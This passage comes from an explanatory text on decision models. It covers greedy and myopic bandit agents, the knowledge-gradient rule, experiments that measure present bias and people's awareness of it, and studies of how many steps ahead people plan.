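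Evans and colleagues report a similar success for a noisy agent with C_g = 1 and α = 10. Over 100 trials with two arms, its average reward was close to that of an agent that knew the better arm from the start. The example is favourable, though, because the agent's prior overrates the worse arm. The agent expects that arm to pay 0.75 when the true expected payoff is 0.375, so even a greedy agent would try it first and discover the mistake. An agent that underrates the better arm has no immediate reason to try it, so exploration is harder to replace in that case.

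### Greedy agents that stop too soon

Without noise, an agent with C_g = 1 may settle on the worse arm forever. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The agent starts with one sample of each and always picks the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm's sample is 0 and the worse arm's is 1. The worse arm's average then stays above 0, even if all its later samples are 0, so the agent never tries the better arm again. In that case, its expected reward over 1,000 choices is 100 units lower than if it had always chosen the better arm.

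A greedy agent that starts with more data is less likely to never choose the better option, but the risk falls slowly. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study a series of customers who read all earlier reviews and each choose one of two products. No customer has a reason to experiment for later customers' benefit, so together they behave like a single greedy agent. If the two products are close enough in quality, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better one falls no faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews of each product. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many reviews. The expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers, whereas with good bandit algorithms it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

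The result also holds for customers who aren't strictly greedy. They may lean towards optimism or pessimism, or choose partly at random, provided that their estimates stay within a confidence interval whose width is a fixed number of standard errors. Pessimism doesn't help, but a small fraction of optimists can greatly reduce the loss, because they try the product that others have dismissed and their reviews inform everyone.

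Softmax noise with a fixed α falls outside these conditions. It gives every arm some chance on every trial, however strong the evidence against it, so the agent can't ignore the better arm forever. But the agent never stops making errors, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of trials. In the bandit with one uncertain arm, the noisy agent still picks the wrong arm about once in 150 trials after it has learned everything.

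### The knowledge-gradient rule

With C_m = 1, the update-myopic agent follows a rule that operations researchers call the knowledge gradient. Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, where they also compare it with human choices, give its formula for bandits. The agent picks the arm k with the highest value of

θ_k + m × v_k

where θ_k is the arm's expected reward, m is the number of trials left after this one, and v_k is the expected rise in the best θ from one more observation of arm k. In the bandit with one uncertain arm, the best θ is now 0.5. After one try of the uncertain arm it will be 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.65 on average, so v is 0.15. The uncertain arm scores 0.3 + 0.15m, which exceeds 0.5 once m is at least 2. This is the same threshold of three trials as before.

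The factor m makes the agent explore more when many trials remain, since a small improvement then benefits many later trials. The agent can also explore repeatedly because it decides again after each observation, even though it always expects the next observation to be its last. The rule also avoids most of the computation that exact planning requires.

*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) describes how Ryzhov and colleagues adapted the knowledge gradient rule to problems where each trial yields a reward as well as information. Some of the methods for such problems come from tasks where trials only inform a final decision, like laboratory tests before a firm chooses a product. For ranking problems of that kind, *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) reports that the rule is optimal when one measurement remains,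 and that it finds the best option as the number of measurements tends to infinity.

Evans and colleagues also compared an update-myopic agent with the optimal planner on two-armed bandits with five trials, and found similar scores. Ten runs of such a short problem are weak evidence that the two perform equally well, and Evans and colleagues ask readers of the textbook how they would improve on it. They argue that bandits suit the update-myopic agent because it can sample any arm at any time, so even with C_m = 1 it considers every observation it could make.

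But it considers each observation separately, and sometimes one observation is worthless when two are valuable. Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability that is either 0.9 or 0.1. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the probability is 0.9. One success would raise the risky arm's expected reward from 0.18 to 0.5, which is still less than 0.6, so v is 0 and an agent with C_m = 1 never tries the risky arm, however many trials remain. Two successes would raise the expected reward to 0.82, so an agent with C_m = 2 explores if at least 25 trials are left. The guarantee for ranking problems doesn't apply here because it assumes beliefs under which a single measurement always has some chance of changing which option looks best.

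### Restaurant search

Outside bandit problems, an agent may have to travel before it can learn anything useful. In the textbook's restaurant search, someone looks for dinner in a foreign city without a smartphone. They can judge a restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3. B and C could each have any quality from 0 to 5. D and E are farther away. One of them has a quality of 5 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which. Each step reduces the agent's utility by 0.01.

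The optimal planner walks to D and E, looks inside and eats at the good one, for a reward of 5 minus a small penalty for walking. If the walk takes more than C_m steps, an update-myopic agent sees no benefit in going. Its plan assumes that it will still be unable to tell the two restaurants apart when it arrives, so it expects an average of 2.5 from either, less than the 3 it can get at A.

The agent may still explore nearby restaurants. If B is within C_m steps, the agent expects to see B's quality and to eat there only if it is better than A. The better of the two has an average quality of 3.5, so looking at B is worth a short detour. The agent therefore goes to A or investigates one of the nearer restaurants, and misses a guaranteed quality of 5. If it came within C_m steps of D, it would find the pair attractive.

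A larger reward would not necessarily bring the agent to D and E. If their qualities were 0 and 5.9, each would still seem worth less than A. Raising C_m enough to cover the walk would solve the problem, as would a sign at the agent's starting point that named the good restaurant. By contrast, if D and E are beyond a reward-myopic agent's cutoff, it ignores the food there, so even the sign would not help.

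### What each agent gets wrong about its later self

Evans and colleagues point out that the update-myopic agent resembles the naive hyperbolic discounter because both assign the wrong delay to their future selves. The reward-myopic agent does the same. All three agents increase the delay with each future step they imagine, but the delay is back at zero whenever they act. The table compares what each agent expects of its later self, d steps from now and before any cutoff, with what that self will do.

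| Agent | Expects its later self to | Its later self will |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic | weigh rewards by 1/(1 + kd), 1/(1 + k(d + 1)), ... | weigh them by 1, 1/(1 + k), ... |
| Reward-myopic | look ahead C_g − d steps | look ahead C_g steps |
| Update-myopic | learn from C_m − d more observations | learn from every observation, each time expecting C_m more |

For example, at the start of the fork problem, the reward-myopic agent with C_g = 4 expects to consider only times 2 and 3 when it reaches the fork. It changes its mind there because it actually considers times 2 to 5.

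The reward-myopic agent can overrate a plan if the cutoff hides costs, or underrate it if the cutoff hides rewards. The update-myopic agent can underestimate what the best plan would earn but can't overestimate it, because ignoring an observation, as the agent assumes it will, is always one of its options.

A programmer can make a hyperbolic discounter sophisticated by changing one delay to zero, but a reward-myopic agent's prediction can't be corrected so easily. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows that decisions with a moving horizon are inconsistent even in a simple investment problem, and explains why the usual remedy of anticipating one's later choices doesn't suit them. To predict tomorrow's choice, the agent must consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day further than today's. Tomorrow's choice depends on the next day's, and so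 on into the distant future. An agent that did all this might as well plan with the longer horizon. Similarly, an update-myopic agent would have to work through all the observations it might still make to predict its later choices correctly, which is the computation that C_m was meant to avoid.

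## Testing whether people are present-biased and whether they foresee it

Whether Fred is present-biased and whether he foresees it depend on two numbers, his β and his belief about it, β̂. An experimenter can estimate β by having someone choose between the same two outcomes twice, once well in advance and again when one of them is immediate. To estimate β̂, the experimenter also needs to know what the person expected to choose the second time.

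### Why money is a poor test

For decades most researchers tested for present bias by asking people to choose between sums of money on different dates. But the models discount enjoyment and suffering according to when they happen, which may not be when cash arrives. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $110 in a week, and can borrow at 1 per cent a week. However present-biased she is, she should take the $110, because she can borrow $100, spend it today, repay $101 out of the $110 and keep $9. Researchers can therefore learn something about her access to credit from her choice, but almost nothing about β.

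Another problem is that a person who doubts the experimenter will pay next month takes the money today, which looks exactly like present bias. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, cite several studies in which average time inconsistency over money nearly disappeared once the experimenters made early and late payments equally reliable and convenient. Choices between sums paid at different dates may also look hyperbolic simply because they are hard to evaluate.

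Some careful experiments do find present bias for money. Many researchers had delayed even the "immediate" payment by a few hours to make it as inconvenient as the later one. *How Soon is Now?* removed that delay for some of its 494 participants in Kenya by sending money to their phones straight after the session, and found strong present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found it for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high-school students. But Augenblick and colleagues found very little present bias when they paid Berkeley students cash on the spot. The results may differ because people with few savings and little credit tend to spend a payment on the day they get it, so their choices about money are closer to choices about consumption.

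### Allocating unpleasant work

Because people can't save work the way they save money, Augenblick and colleagues had them choose when to do tedious tasks. They recruited 102 students for seven weeks and analysed the 80 who finished and whose choices responded to the terms on offer. The two jobs were transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in the video game Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Participants received $100 in the seventh week if they completed everything, so their choices affected when they worked but not what they earned.

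In week 1, each participant divided about 50 tasks of each job between weeks 2 and 3, at each of five exchange rates between work in one week and work in the other. In week 2, with the work due that day, they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw picked one of the 20 allocations, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone also did ten compulsory tasks of each job every week before deciding, so they knew what the work was like and couldn't avoid logging in one week by allocating all the work to the other.

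To get from these choices to β, Augenblick and colleagues assume that doing e tasks in a week costs (e + 10)^γ, where 10 is the compulsory minimum and γ measures how quickly extra work becomes more unpleasant. With an even exchange rate and δ = 1, the best split in week 2 satisfies

((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ − 1) = β

where e₁ is the work for that day and e₂ the work for the following week. In week 1 both dates lie in the future, so β cancels and the right-hand side is 1. The exchange rates reveal γ, because a person who doesn't mind long sessions shifts more work to whichever week has the better terms. The change between week 1 and week 2 then reveals β.

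The estimates were β = 0.89 and γ = 1.59. Someone with those values splits 50 tasks evenly when deciding in advance, but on the day wants to do about 21 or 22 and leave the rest. Across all the exchange rates, participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier week when deciding in advance and 24.1 when deciding on the day, a cut of 9 per cent. For money, the estimate of β was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the analysis included.

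Individuals varied a lot around these averages. For effort, 56 per cent of participants had an estimated β below 0.99, while 29 per cent had the opposite bias and chose to do more work once it was due. Among the 75 people who also made the choices about money, the two measures of β had a correlation of −0.05, so in this sample a person's choices between payments would not have helped predict whether they put off work.

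*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) varied the pay instead. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They also chose 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had just finished some than when they were about to start. The paper calls this projection bias, since a tired person seems to plan as if she will still be tired later. An experimenter who collected advance choices from rested people and same-day choices from tired ones would therefore overestimate present bias.

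Some people do unpleasant work early rather than put it off. In *Task completion without commitment*, 50 of 82 participants were time-consistent in every test, and 29 of those 50 did the task on the first day whenever they could, even if waiting would have meant less effort. A quasi-hyperbolic model would need a β above 1 to fit this behavior. Participants had to log in every day and received reminders, so they weren't finishing early to save a login or to avoid forgetting. Some people may like to get a chore out of the way, and the models have no term for the discomfort of having a task still to do.

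### What the pooled estimates show

A journal is more likely to publish a study that finds clear present bias than one that finds none. This distorts the published results of small studies most, because their estimates are noisy and an estimate of β must be far below 1 to be statistically significant. If small studies report lower values of β than large ones, a meta-analyst can use the pattern to estimate what the average would be without this selection.

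*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divided a budget between dates. On average people were present-biased, though there were modest signs that researchers had over-reported present bias. Whether the reward was money explained more of the variation in estimates than any other factor, but the gap between money and other rewards shrank after correcting for over-reporting. For effort, the corrected average of β was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the correction method.

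*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies and a wider range of methods. The corrected β is 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. For effort, β is about 0.82, and present bias is stronger for things people consume.

*Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) describes two examples of such consumption. In one experiment, 66 per cent of people choosing a film for the same evening picked a lowbrow one, compared with 37 per cent choosing for the following Tuesday and 29 per cent for the Tuesday after that. In the other, 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction stated what they would pay for an extra dose of a drug that reduces craving. Those who had just had their regular dose valued an extra one at $50 if they got it that day and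 $35 if they got it five days later. Those still waiting for their regular dose valued it at $75 and $60. If present bias explains the whole difference, β is 0.7 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, though 13 people are far too few for a precise estimate.

Suppose δ is close to 1, and let g be the pleasure Fred gets from a day's smoking and h the harm it does him later. He smokes today if g is greater than βh, and he plans not to smoke tomorrow if g is less than h. With β = 0.9, he does both only if the pleasure is worth between 90 and 100 per cent of the harm. With β = 0.7, the range is 70 to 100 per cent. The estimates for effort can therefore explain a smoker who keeps planning to quit but doesn't only if the pleasure and the harm are almost equal.

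### Stronger bias when the consequence is certain

Most of these experiments may understate present bias, because participants know that any one choice will probably not take effect, whereas Fred knows he can smoke the cigarette in his hand. In week 2 of the study by Augenblick and colleagues, each allocation had a 9 per cent chance of taking effect.

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, having only a 9 per cent chance of having to carry out a choice shouldn't matter, because it scales down the costs in both weeks equally and leaves the best split the same. But Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, cites older evidence that uncertainty does change people's hypothetical choices. When both payments were certain, 82 per cent of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by a further 26 weeks. When each payment had a one-in-two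 chance of arriving, the figures were 39 and 33 per cent, so most of the extra impatience about the present disappeared.

Reddinger tested for present bias with real work, analysing the choices of the 180 online workers who completed all three sessions. They divided 360 tasks, each of which involved counting the zeros in a string of digits, between two Wednesdays a week apart. They chose on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday. In the usual arrangement, where each of ten choices had a 10 per cent chance of counting, β was 0.895. Another group knew from the start which exchange rate would apply, and learned before choosing on Wednesday whether that day's choice would count. Among those told it would, β was 0.281.

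| What participants knew when choosing on Wednesday | Chance that the choice counts | β (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the rate nor the day that would count | 10% | 0.895 (0.058) |
| The day only | 20% | 0.775 (0.128) |
| The rate only | 50% | 0.336 (0.213) |
| Both | 100% | 0.281 (0.190) |

A β of 0.281 is extreme. On Monday, someone with the δ and the cost of effort that Reddinger estimated would assign about 126 tasks to the first Wednesday. When that day came, she would want to do about 105 if her β were 0.895, and almost none if it were 0.281.

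The experiment gives good evidence that the usual method weakens present bias, but it doesn't show that certainty itself lowers β. When participants knew only the rate and their choice had a 50 per cent chance of counting, β was almost as low as under full certainty, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.73). Perhaps people took the decision more seriously once a single exchange rate mattered, or perhaps a 50 per cent chance is enough to make the work feel real. The two low estimates also rely on choices at one exchange rate, so Reddinger had to use δ and the cost of effort from the group with the usual arrangement. Until someone repeats the experiment, 0.28 is better treated as a sign that β depends on the situation than as a value to use in a model.

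### Comparing predictions with choices

The most direct way to measure β̂ is to ask people what they will choose and then see what they do choose. Experimenters usually pay for accurate predictions, but the payment has to be small. If it were large, a sophisticated person could predict that she will work hard in order to give her later self a reason to do it.

Augenblick and Rabin's participants predicted how much work they would choose to do on later dates and generally overestimated it. The estimates imply that they foresaw at most 24 per cent of their present bias. With β = 0.83, that puts β̂ at 0.96 or higher, close to full naivete. A later experiment by Anastassia Fedyk gave a similar result. Her participants had a β between 0.82 and 0.86 but predicted no present bias in themselves. Their estimate of other people's β was 0.87, which was nearly correct, so they apparently knew about present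 bias but didn't apply that knowledge to themselves.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, question how these two studies estimated β̂. In both, participants always received their pay after the work was due. When the work is due today, a participant weighs the full effort against the later pay, which she multiplies by β. Her prediction of that choice depends on how much she expects to discount the pay. If she is present-biased about effort but not about money, she can predict the choice correctly without knowing about her bias. Her lack of self-knowledge would show only if she had to predict a choice about work due after the day of the choice. Augenblick and Rabin avoided the problem by assuming that β is the same for money as for effort, and that β̂ is too.

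Cerrone and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their online experiment lasted three days and paid everyone on the third. On day 1, participants predicted how much work they would choose on day 2, both for that day and for day 3. Someone who foresees her present bias about effort should predict that she will choose less for day 2 than for day 3. The 80 participants in the main analysis chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, and predicted a difference of 10 per cent. For effort, β was between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̂ between 0.80 and 0.88, so participants anticipated roughly 60 per cent of their bias. For money, β was close to 1 on average.

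| Experiment | β for money | β for effort | β̂ for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 | not measured |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 (shared) | 0.83 (shared) | at least 0.96 (shared) |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.93–1.09 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

The evidence for partial naivete in the newer study is weaker than these ranges suggest. The difference between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant, so participants might have been fully sophisticated. When Cerrone and colleagues allowed separate parameters for money and effort, they also couldn't rule out a β̂ of 1. The two studies may also disagree because Cerrone and colleagues asked people to predict their choices a day ahead, while the earlier experiments had a week between sessions. It is presumably easier to foresee how one will feel tomorrow than in a week.

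### Demand for commitment

Economists often infer sophistication from a willingness to restrict one's own later choices, since a naive agent sees no need to. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants raise the chance that their advance allocation would count, instead of their later one, from the usual 10 per cent to 90 per cent. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 participants (59 per cent) chose to commit.

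That proportion alone proves little, since 80 people tossing coins would produce at least 47 heads or at least 47 tails about one time in seven. The stronger evidence is that, in the first three weeks, those who later chose commitment had cut their work by 3.6 tasks when it came due, compared with 0.9 for the others. Their β was also lower, at 0.835 against 0.965. This pattern makes it less likely that people cut their work only because the tasks proved harder than expected, as such people would have wanted to stay free to change their plans.

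Hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for commitment. But the commitment would have moved only about three minutes of work from one week to another, so even a fully sophisticated person might not have valued it at more than that. Crawford notes that companies sell surprisingly little commitment on its own, and that most of it comes attached to something else, like the obligatory monthly payments on a mortgage.

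A sophisticated person may also have good reasons to refuse commitment. She might fall ill on the day she has promised to work, or she might expect to break the promise anyway and have to pay the penalty. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Carrera and colleagues in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who reverse their preferences because they foresee the future imperfectly, and who have no wish to commit. Someone who turns down a commitment may therefore be naive, sophisticated but cautious, or not present-biased.

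Accepting commitment doesn't prove full sophistication. Crawford describes a course for professionals at MIT in which one class could set its own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Of its 51 students, 37 set deadlines before the end of term, which a time-consistent person would have no reason to do. But the class's average grade was 86, compared with 89 in another class with evenly spaced compulsory deadlines. If the classes were otherwise alike, students who fully understood their bias should have done at least as well, since they could have chosen the same deadlines. Partial naivete fits these results better than full naivete or full sophistication, because partially naive people have a reason to want deadlines but may set them badly.

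Gym contracts are a more ambiguous sign of naivete. In one study that Crawford summarises, members paid $75 a month and went four times a month, or about $19 per visit, when they could have paid $10 per visit. They may have overestimated how often they would go. But a sophisticated member might choose to overpay somewhat because having no fee at the door makes it easier to go.

### Learning about one's own bias

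If people learned quickly from broken plans, failing to foresee their present bias would matter only in new situations. *Self-Control at Work* (2015) studied employees who could choose a contract that paid their usual piece rate if they met a target and a lower rate if they missed it. Those whose output rose most around payday, a sign of present bias, were more likely to choose this contract, and their output increased more under it. The link between the payday effect and contract choice grew stronger with experience, as we would expect if workers gradually learned about their self-control problems.

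Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tested learning more directly in *Learning About One's Self* (2022). Participants predicted their effort on an unpleasant task, did the work, and then repeated both steps for a second date. At first they underestimated their present bias. After seeing their effort on the first date, they revised their predictions about as much as Bayes' rule requires, even if the second task was different. This counts against O'Donoghue and Rabin's suggestion that such lessons don't carry over from one task to the next. But participants also underestimated how much they would learn from the first date, so people may not seek out such experience.

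Borrowers also seem to learn from experience. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked customers of a large payday lender how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances, while the rest were right on average. Most customers would also pay for an incentive to stay out of debt, which suggests they expected to be tempted. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found less foresight about phones. People used social media less when they could limit their own screen time, so they were somewhat aware of the problem, but they still underestimated their future use. Borrowers may have predicted their behavior better because a loan is a distinct event with a bill attached, whereas a few extra minutes on a phone are easy to overlook.

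### Choosing between the models

A naive agent is a reasonable first approximation for an unfamiliar task a week or more away. For a decision people have made many times with clear results, a partially naive or sophisticated agent fits the evidence better. The modeller should also let β vary between people and include some with a β of 1 or more, because every experiment that looked for such people found them.

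Treating a nearly naive person as sophisticated can be a serious mistake. With Augenblick and Rabin's estimates, immediate effort feels 1/0.83 = 1.20 times as great to a person as it really is, but she expects future effort to feel at most 1/0.96 = 1.04 times as great when the time comes. If a task becomes 15 per cent harder with each week of delay, she puts it off every week because she expects to do it the next. After ten weeks it takes about four times the original effort. A sophisticated person with the same present bias (β = 0.83) would never spend more than 1.20 times the minimum effort.

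The same mistake has the opposite effect when the reward comes first, as with the cinema coupon. The modeller may then predict that people will lose self-control, even though they hold out for a while because they overestimate their willpower.

A modeller who can ask only one extra question should ask people to predict their own behaviour. Suppose a smoker's cravings vary, so that the pleasure of smoking on a given day is equally likely to be worth anything from 60 to 100 per cent of the later harm. With β = 0.7, he smokes on three days out of four, but records of those days can't show whether he expected to smoke. Asked about the next 30 days, he would predict no smoking if he were naive, 15 days if he believed his β was 0.8 (β̂ = 0.8), and 22 or 23 if he were sophisticated.

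## Measuring how many steps ahead people plan

Planning depth is harder to measure than present bias, because a person who looks three steps ahead and one who looks eight often make the same first move. Researchers therefore set tasks in which some choices depend on distant rewards, and fit models that plan different numbers of steps ahead to people's choices. Each model assigns a probability to every choice a person made, and the product of these probabilities measures how well the model predicts that person's choices. To compare the models, researchers either penalise those with more parameters or test each model on choices left out of the fitting.

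Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 3 at either step 2 or step 5. The table shows how often each of four planners with softmax noise chooses the reward of 3.

| Planner | The 3 arrives at step 2 | The 3 arrives at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full look-ahead, α = 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Full look-ahead, α = 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Cutoff at C_g = 3, α = 1 | 88% | 27% |
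| 20% chance of stopping before each further step, α = 1 | 80% | 56% |

Noise makes a planner worse at both problems, while the cutoff affects only the problem whose reward lies beyond it. If a person takes the 3 in eight of ten near problems and three of ten far ones, those choices are over ten times as likely under the planner with the cutoff as under full look-ahead at any α, but only about three times as likely as under random stopping. Twenty choices can therefore show that someone doesn't look all the way ahead, but not whether their search ends at a cutoff or stops at random.

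The task also has to be deep enough to distinguish planning horizons. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead, then tried to recover the horizon from five runs of each. The planners paid to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree and then picked a path. With trees two levels deep, the best guess was right a third of the time, no better than chance. With six levels, it was right only 72 per cent of the time, even though the fitted model was the one that had produced the data.

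### Stopping the search after a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. The volunteers first memorised the map. In each round they started from a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, so the longest rounds had 256 possible sequences. Most moves either won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence. A few brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group.

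In 77 per cent of choices, people pressed the button that a planner searching every sequence to the end valued more highly. The fit improved when the planner had a constant probability of stopping at each step and counting everything beyond as zero. It improved again when that probability could differ after a large loss, and for 40 of the 46 people the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

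Suppose a loss of 70 pence leads to a gain of 140. Someone who stops thinking ahead after the loss with probability q values the path at −70 + (1 − q) × 140, which is negative when q is above one half. This pruning didn't reduce earnings in the group with the 140-pence loss, where an equally good path always avoided the loss. It reduced earnings most in the group with the 70-pence loss. Yet a model with separate stopping probabilities for each group did no better than a model without them. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, which people don't adjust according to how much it reduces their earnings.

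Loss aversion could have produced choices that look like pruning, where a person ignores whatever follows a large loss. If a path has a loss of 100 and then a gain of 140, someone who adds up both but counts the loss as 240 will value the path at −100, the same as someone who prunes it. When Huys and colleagues gave each payoff its own weight in the model, large losses counted about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, and pruning still improved the fit.

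Their model of limited look-ahead amounts to exponential discounting. Computing every way a random search might stop was impractical, so they used an average in which each further step counts for a constant fraction of the one before. Fitting the model therefore can't distinguish people who fail to look ahead from people who look ahead but care less about later outcomes. An agent that discounts this way also doesn't change its plans, apart from noise. This holds even if the search is more likely to stop after large losses, because the agent discounts what follows a given move by the same amount whenever it considers that move. None of their models had the reward-myopic agent's moving cutoff.

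### Filling in the rest from habit

A person who plans only a few steps ahead may give the later steps a rough value learned from past results, rather than counting them as zero. Psychologists call this a habitual or cached value. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, designed a three-stage task to detect whether people do this. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which led to its usual second-stage state 70 per cent of the time and to the other state otherwise. A second choice led in the same way to one of four end states. Only one end state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved.

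After a rewarded trial, a full planner tries to return to the same end state. A planner that looks one step ahead and then relies on habit tries to return to the same second-stage state. A person acting purely from habit repeats the first choice. The three strategies therefore respond differently to the route that led to the reward.

| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
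|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Common, then rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Rare, then common | switch | switch | repeat |
| Rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Thirty students took part, half with two seconds for each choice and half with 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning with habit fitted the first choice best, and adding pure habit did not improve the fit. The group under time pressure gave more weight to the shallower strategy (p < 0.01). The pressure probably made choices noisier too, but noise only weakens a full planner's pattern of choices. It can't make someone repeat a choice more often after "common, then rare" than after "rare, then rare".

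This result rules out the plain reward-myopic agent as an explanation of the shallow planning. Only the end states give a reward, so an agent whose cutoff fell before them would expect no reward from either picture and would choose at random. The mixture is harder to interpret because, although Keramati and colleagues averaged the values from the two strategies, people who planned fully on some trials and shallowly on others would produce much the same pattern. An average depth between one and two therefore may not describe how people made any single choice.

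In the task with six boxes, by contrast, Huys and colleagues found no benefit from substituting learned values for the unsearched part of the tree. The difference may arise because every move between the boxes had its own payoff, so a short search still gave people something to compare. The number of remaining moves also varied, which made a box's average past value a poor guide to what it could still yield. People did use such averages in another way. From one box, they could lose 20 to reach a place where the next move won 140, and they did so 90 per cent of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they still took the loss about 40 per cent of the time, although the other button would have won them 20.

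### Depth and expertise in a board game

A three-stage task cannot measure planning five steps ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) argue that common laboratory tasks limit measurable planning depth in this way, while chess is too complex for precise estimates. They used a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns and try to get four in a row. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a later study that used the same game.

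The fitted model scores each position, explores the most promising lines first and has some probability of stopping after each expansion of the search tree. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* adapts it as a model of expert play. Its average stopping parameter, estimated from people with hours of practice, corresponds to a search about five moves deep. Estimated depth increased as players improved. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats this as a contribution to a long dispute over whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognise patterns.

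The finding doesn't settle that dispute in favour of search, because greater depth may result from better evaluation. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers link better planning to recognising patterns faster and more accurately. A player who immediately sees that a line is bad can spend her time following a better one further. Estimates of depth also depend on the method. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies in which top chess players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

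Comparing planning models shows which one predicts people's moves best, but not how much better a model could do. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained neural networks on a large set of human moves in the four-in-a-row game to estimate how well any model could predict them. If a network predicts much better than the best planning model, people are following some pattern that the planning model leaves out, and the model's fitted depth may partly reflect that pattern instead of how far ahead people plan.

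### Adapting depth to the problem

Eluchans and colleagues tested whether people look further ahead when a problem requires it. Players drew a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 puzzles and could retrace their path after a mistake. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this strategy led to a dead end, and a planner had to consider as many as eight gems at once to have any chance of solving them.

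Eluchans and colleagues analyzed the 65 players, out of 160 recruited, who had tried at least 80 puzzles. They compared the number of gems each player collected before first turning back with the results of eight planners, which considered one to eight gems at a time. In each group of puzzles, the best-fitting planner was the one with the minimum depth those puzzles required. A player who always planned to the same depth should have matched the same planner in every group, so the researchers conclude that people adapt their planning depth to the puzzle.

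I think this overstates how precisely people adapt. The planners' only randomness was in choosing between equally short paths. The deepest planner considers every gem and always finds a solution, so it rarely or never takes a wrong first path. A planner with just enough depth can fail if it chooses badly between equally short paths, so it can account for both success and failure. A player who considered every gem but made a mistake would therefore fit the shallower planner better. Viewing time also didn't rise significantly with the depth a puzzle required, as one would expect it to if players worked out longer plans before starting. They may have planned as they moved instead.

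Evidence from other tasks also supports the broader claim that planning depth varies. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, a model whose depth varied with the situation predicted 65 per cent of people's actions in a simulated road crossing, compared with 55 per cent for a standard model with an unlimited horizon. The variable-depth model also learned a value for whatever lay beyond its cutoff. This result and the effect of time pressure in Keramati and colleagues' experiment suggest that a person's planning depth is not fixed.

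### Planning to learn

Bandit experiments instead test whether people choose an option for what they might learn from it. Zhang and Yu reanalysed an experiment in which 451 people each played 20 games. Each game had 15 trials and four options, and each option paid off with a fixed, unknown probability. Zhang and Yu paired two ways of learning with several rules for choosing. One learner correctly assumed that the probabilities stayed fixed during a game. The other was "forgetful" and assumed that each probability might be redrawn on any trial, so it gave recent results more weight.

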